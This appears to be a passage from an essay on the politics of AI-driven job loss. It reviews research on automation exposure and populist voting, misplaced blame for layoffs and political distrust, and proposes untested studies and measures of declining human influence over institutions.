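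### Why people might blame someone else

People may feel a loss strongly without connecting it to AI or to the decisions that let AI spread. The best evidence comes from research on industrial robots and computers, but these replaced particular tasks, so workers had no reason to fear a general loss of human influence.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people whose likely occupations were more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. They based exposure on the jobs that similar people had held before robots spread, because automation may have affected which job a worker has now. Thomas Kurer's work on routine workers suggests that a sense of falling behind others matters more than poverty. A clerk who keeps her job while its standing declines may turn to the populist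 right even if her income does not fall.

Radical-right parties seldom campaign against robots, and they often oppose the broad welfare programs that would help displaced workers. Nicole Wu looked for an explanation in American survey data from 2016 and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after accounting for other influences on these views. She concluded that people tend to blame foreigners for losses that machines cause. But imports and immigration may affect the same workers, and surveys like this cannot show what caused a particular person's troubles.

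In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang tested whether telling American workers about automation would change their politics. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Her results suggest that correcting misplaced blame takes more than naming the real cause. A party or movement may also have to connect that cause to a remedy.

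*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parties in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, lists remedies they could offer, including income support, retraining, investment and regulation. Income support and retraining address lost pay and skills, but only some kinds of regulation would protect people's influence. A party could therefore respond to anger about jobs without slowing the shift of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

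Voters in 2026 may be less likely than Wu's respondents to overlook technology as a cause of job losses, since two-thirds of Americans expect AI to eliminate many jobs. They could even blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. A company that has lost customers may prefer to say that AI made its staff unnecessary, and Jedlička notes that politics will depend less on the true cause of layoffs than on what the public believes caused them. Voters who blame AI would still have to decide which politician or company to punish.

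Diffuse blame may turn into distrust of politics as a whole. In Jacobs's survey, workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system rigged. The increase was steepest among those who valued their work for purpose, community or status. Welfare checks do little to replace these, which may be why benefits have often failed to stop displaced workers from moving to the populist right. People who think the system is rigged have, in a sense, noticed a loss of influence, but they may vote for a leader who would reduce their influence further.

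### What researchers have not tested

None of the experiments discussed here tests whether people act differently when facing a loss of political influence to AI than when facing an equal gain; Zhang's concerned jobs. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compared people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and found that politics and emotion were more closely tied to the views of those who saw a risk. But participants had chosen these outlooks themselves, so the study can't show what effect a loss or gain frame would have.

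A fairer test could use real decisions about human oversight. One agency might plan to replace its appeals officers with software, while another opens a new program that uses software from the start and campaigners ask it to hire officers. Both groups would be asking for the same protection, but only the first would be losing it. A researcher could send similar people affected by each plan the same letter to sign and count the signatures. If 10 percent signed in one group and 12 percent in the other, she would need nearly 4,000 people in each to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the result would concern the loss of influence over one's own case, which people are more likely to notice than a decline in what elections can achieve.

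The broader decline is also hard to measure because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, we lack external reference points for judging how well society's institutions still serve people. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws are for people to understand. These figures would be rough, and more complicated laws don't necessarily mean citizens have less power. But campaigners could cite a published figure and compare it with last year's, as they can with the minimum wage.
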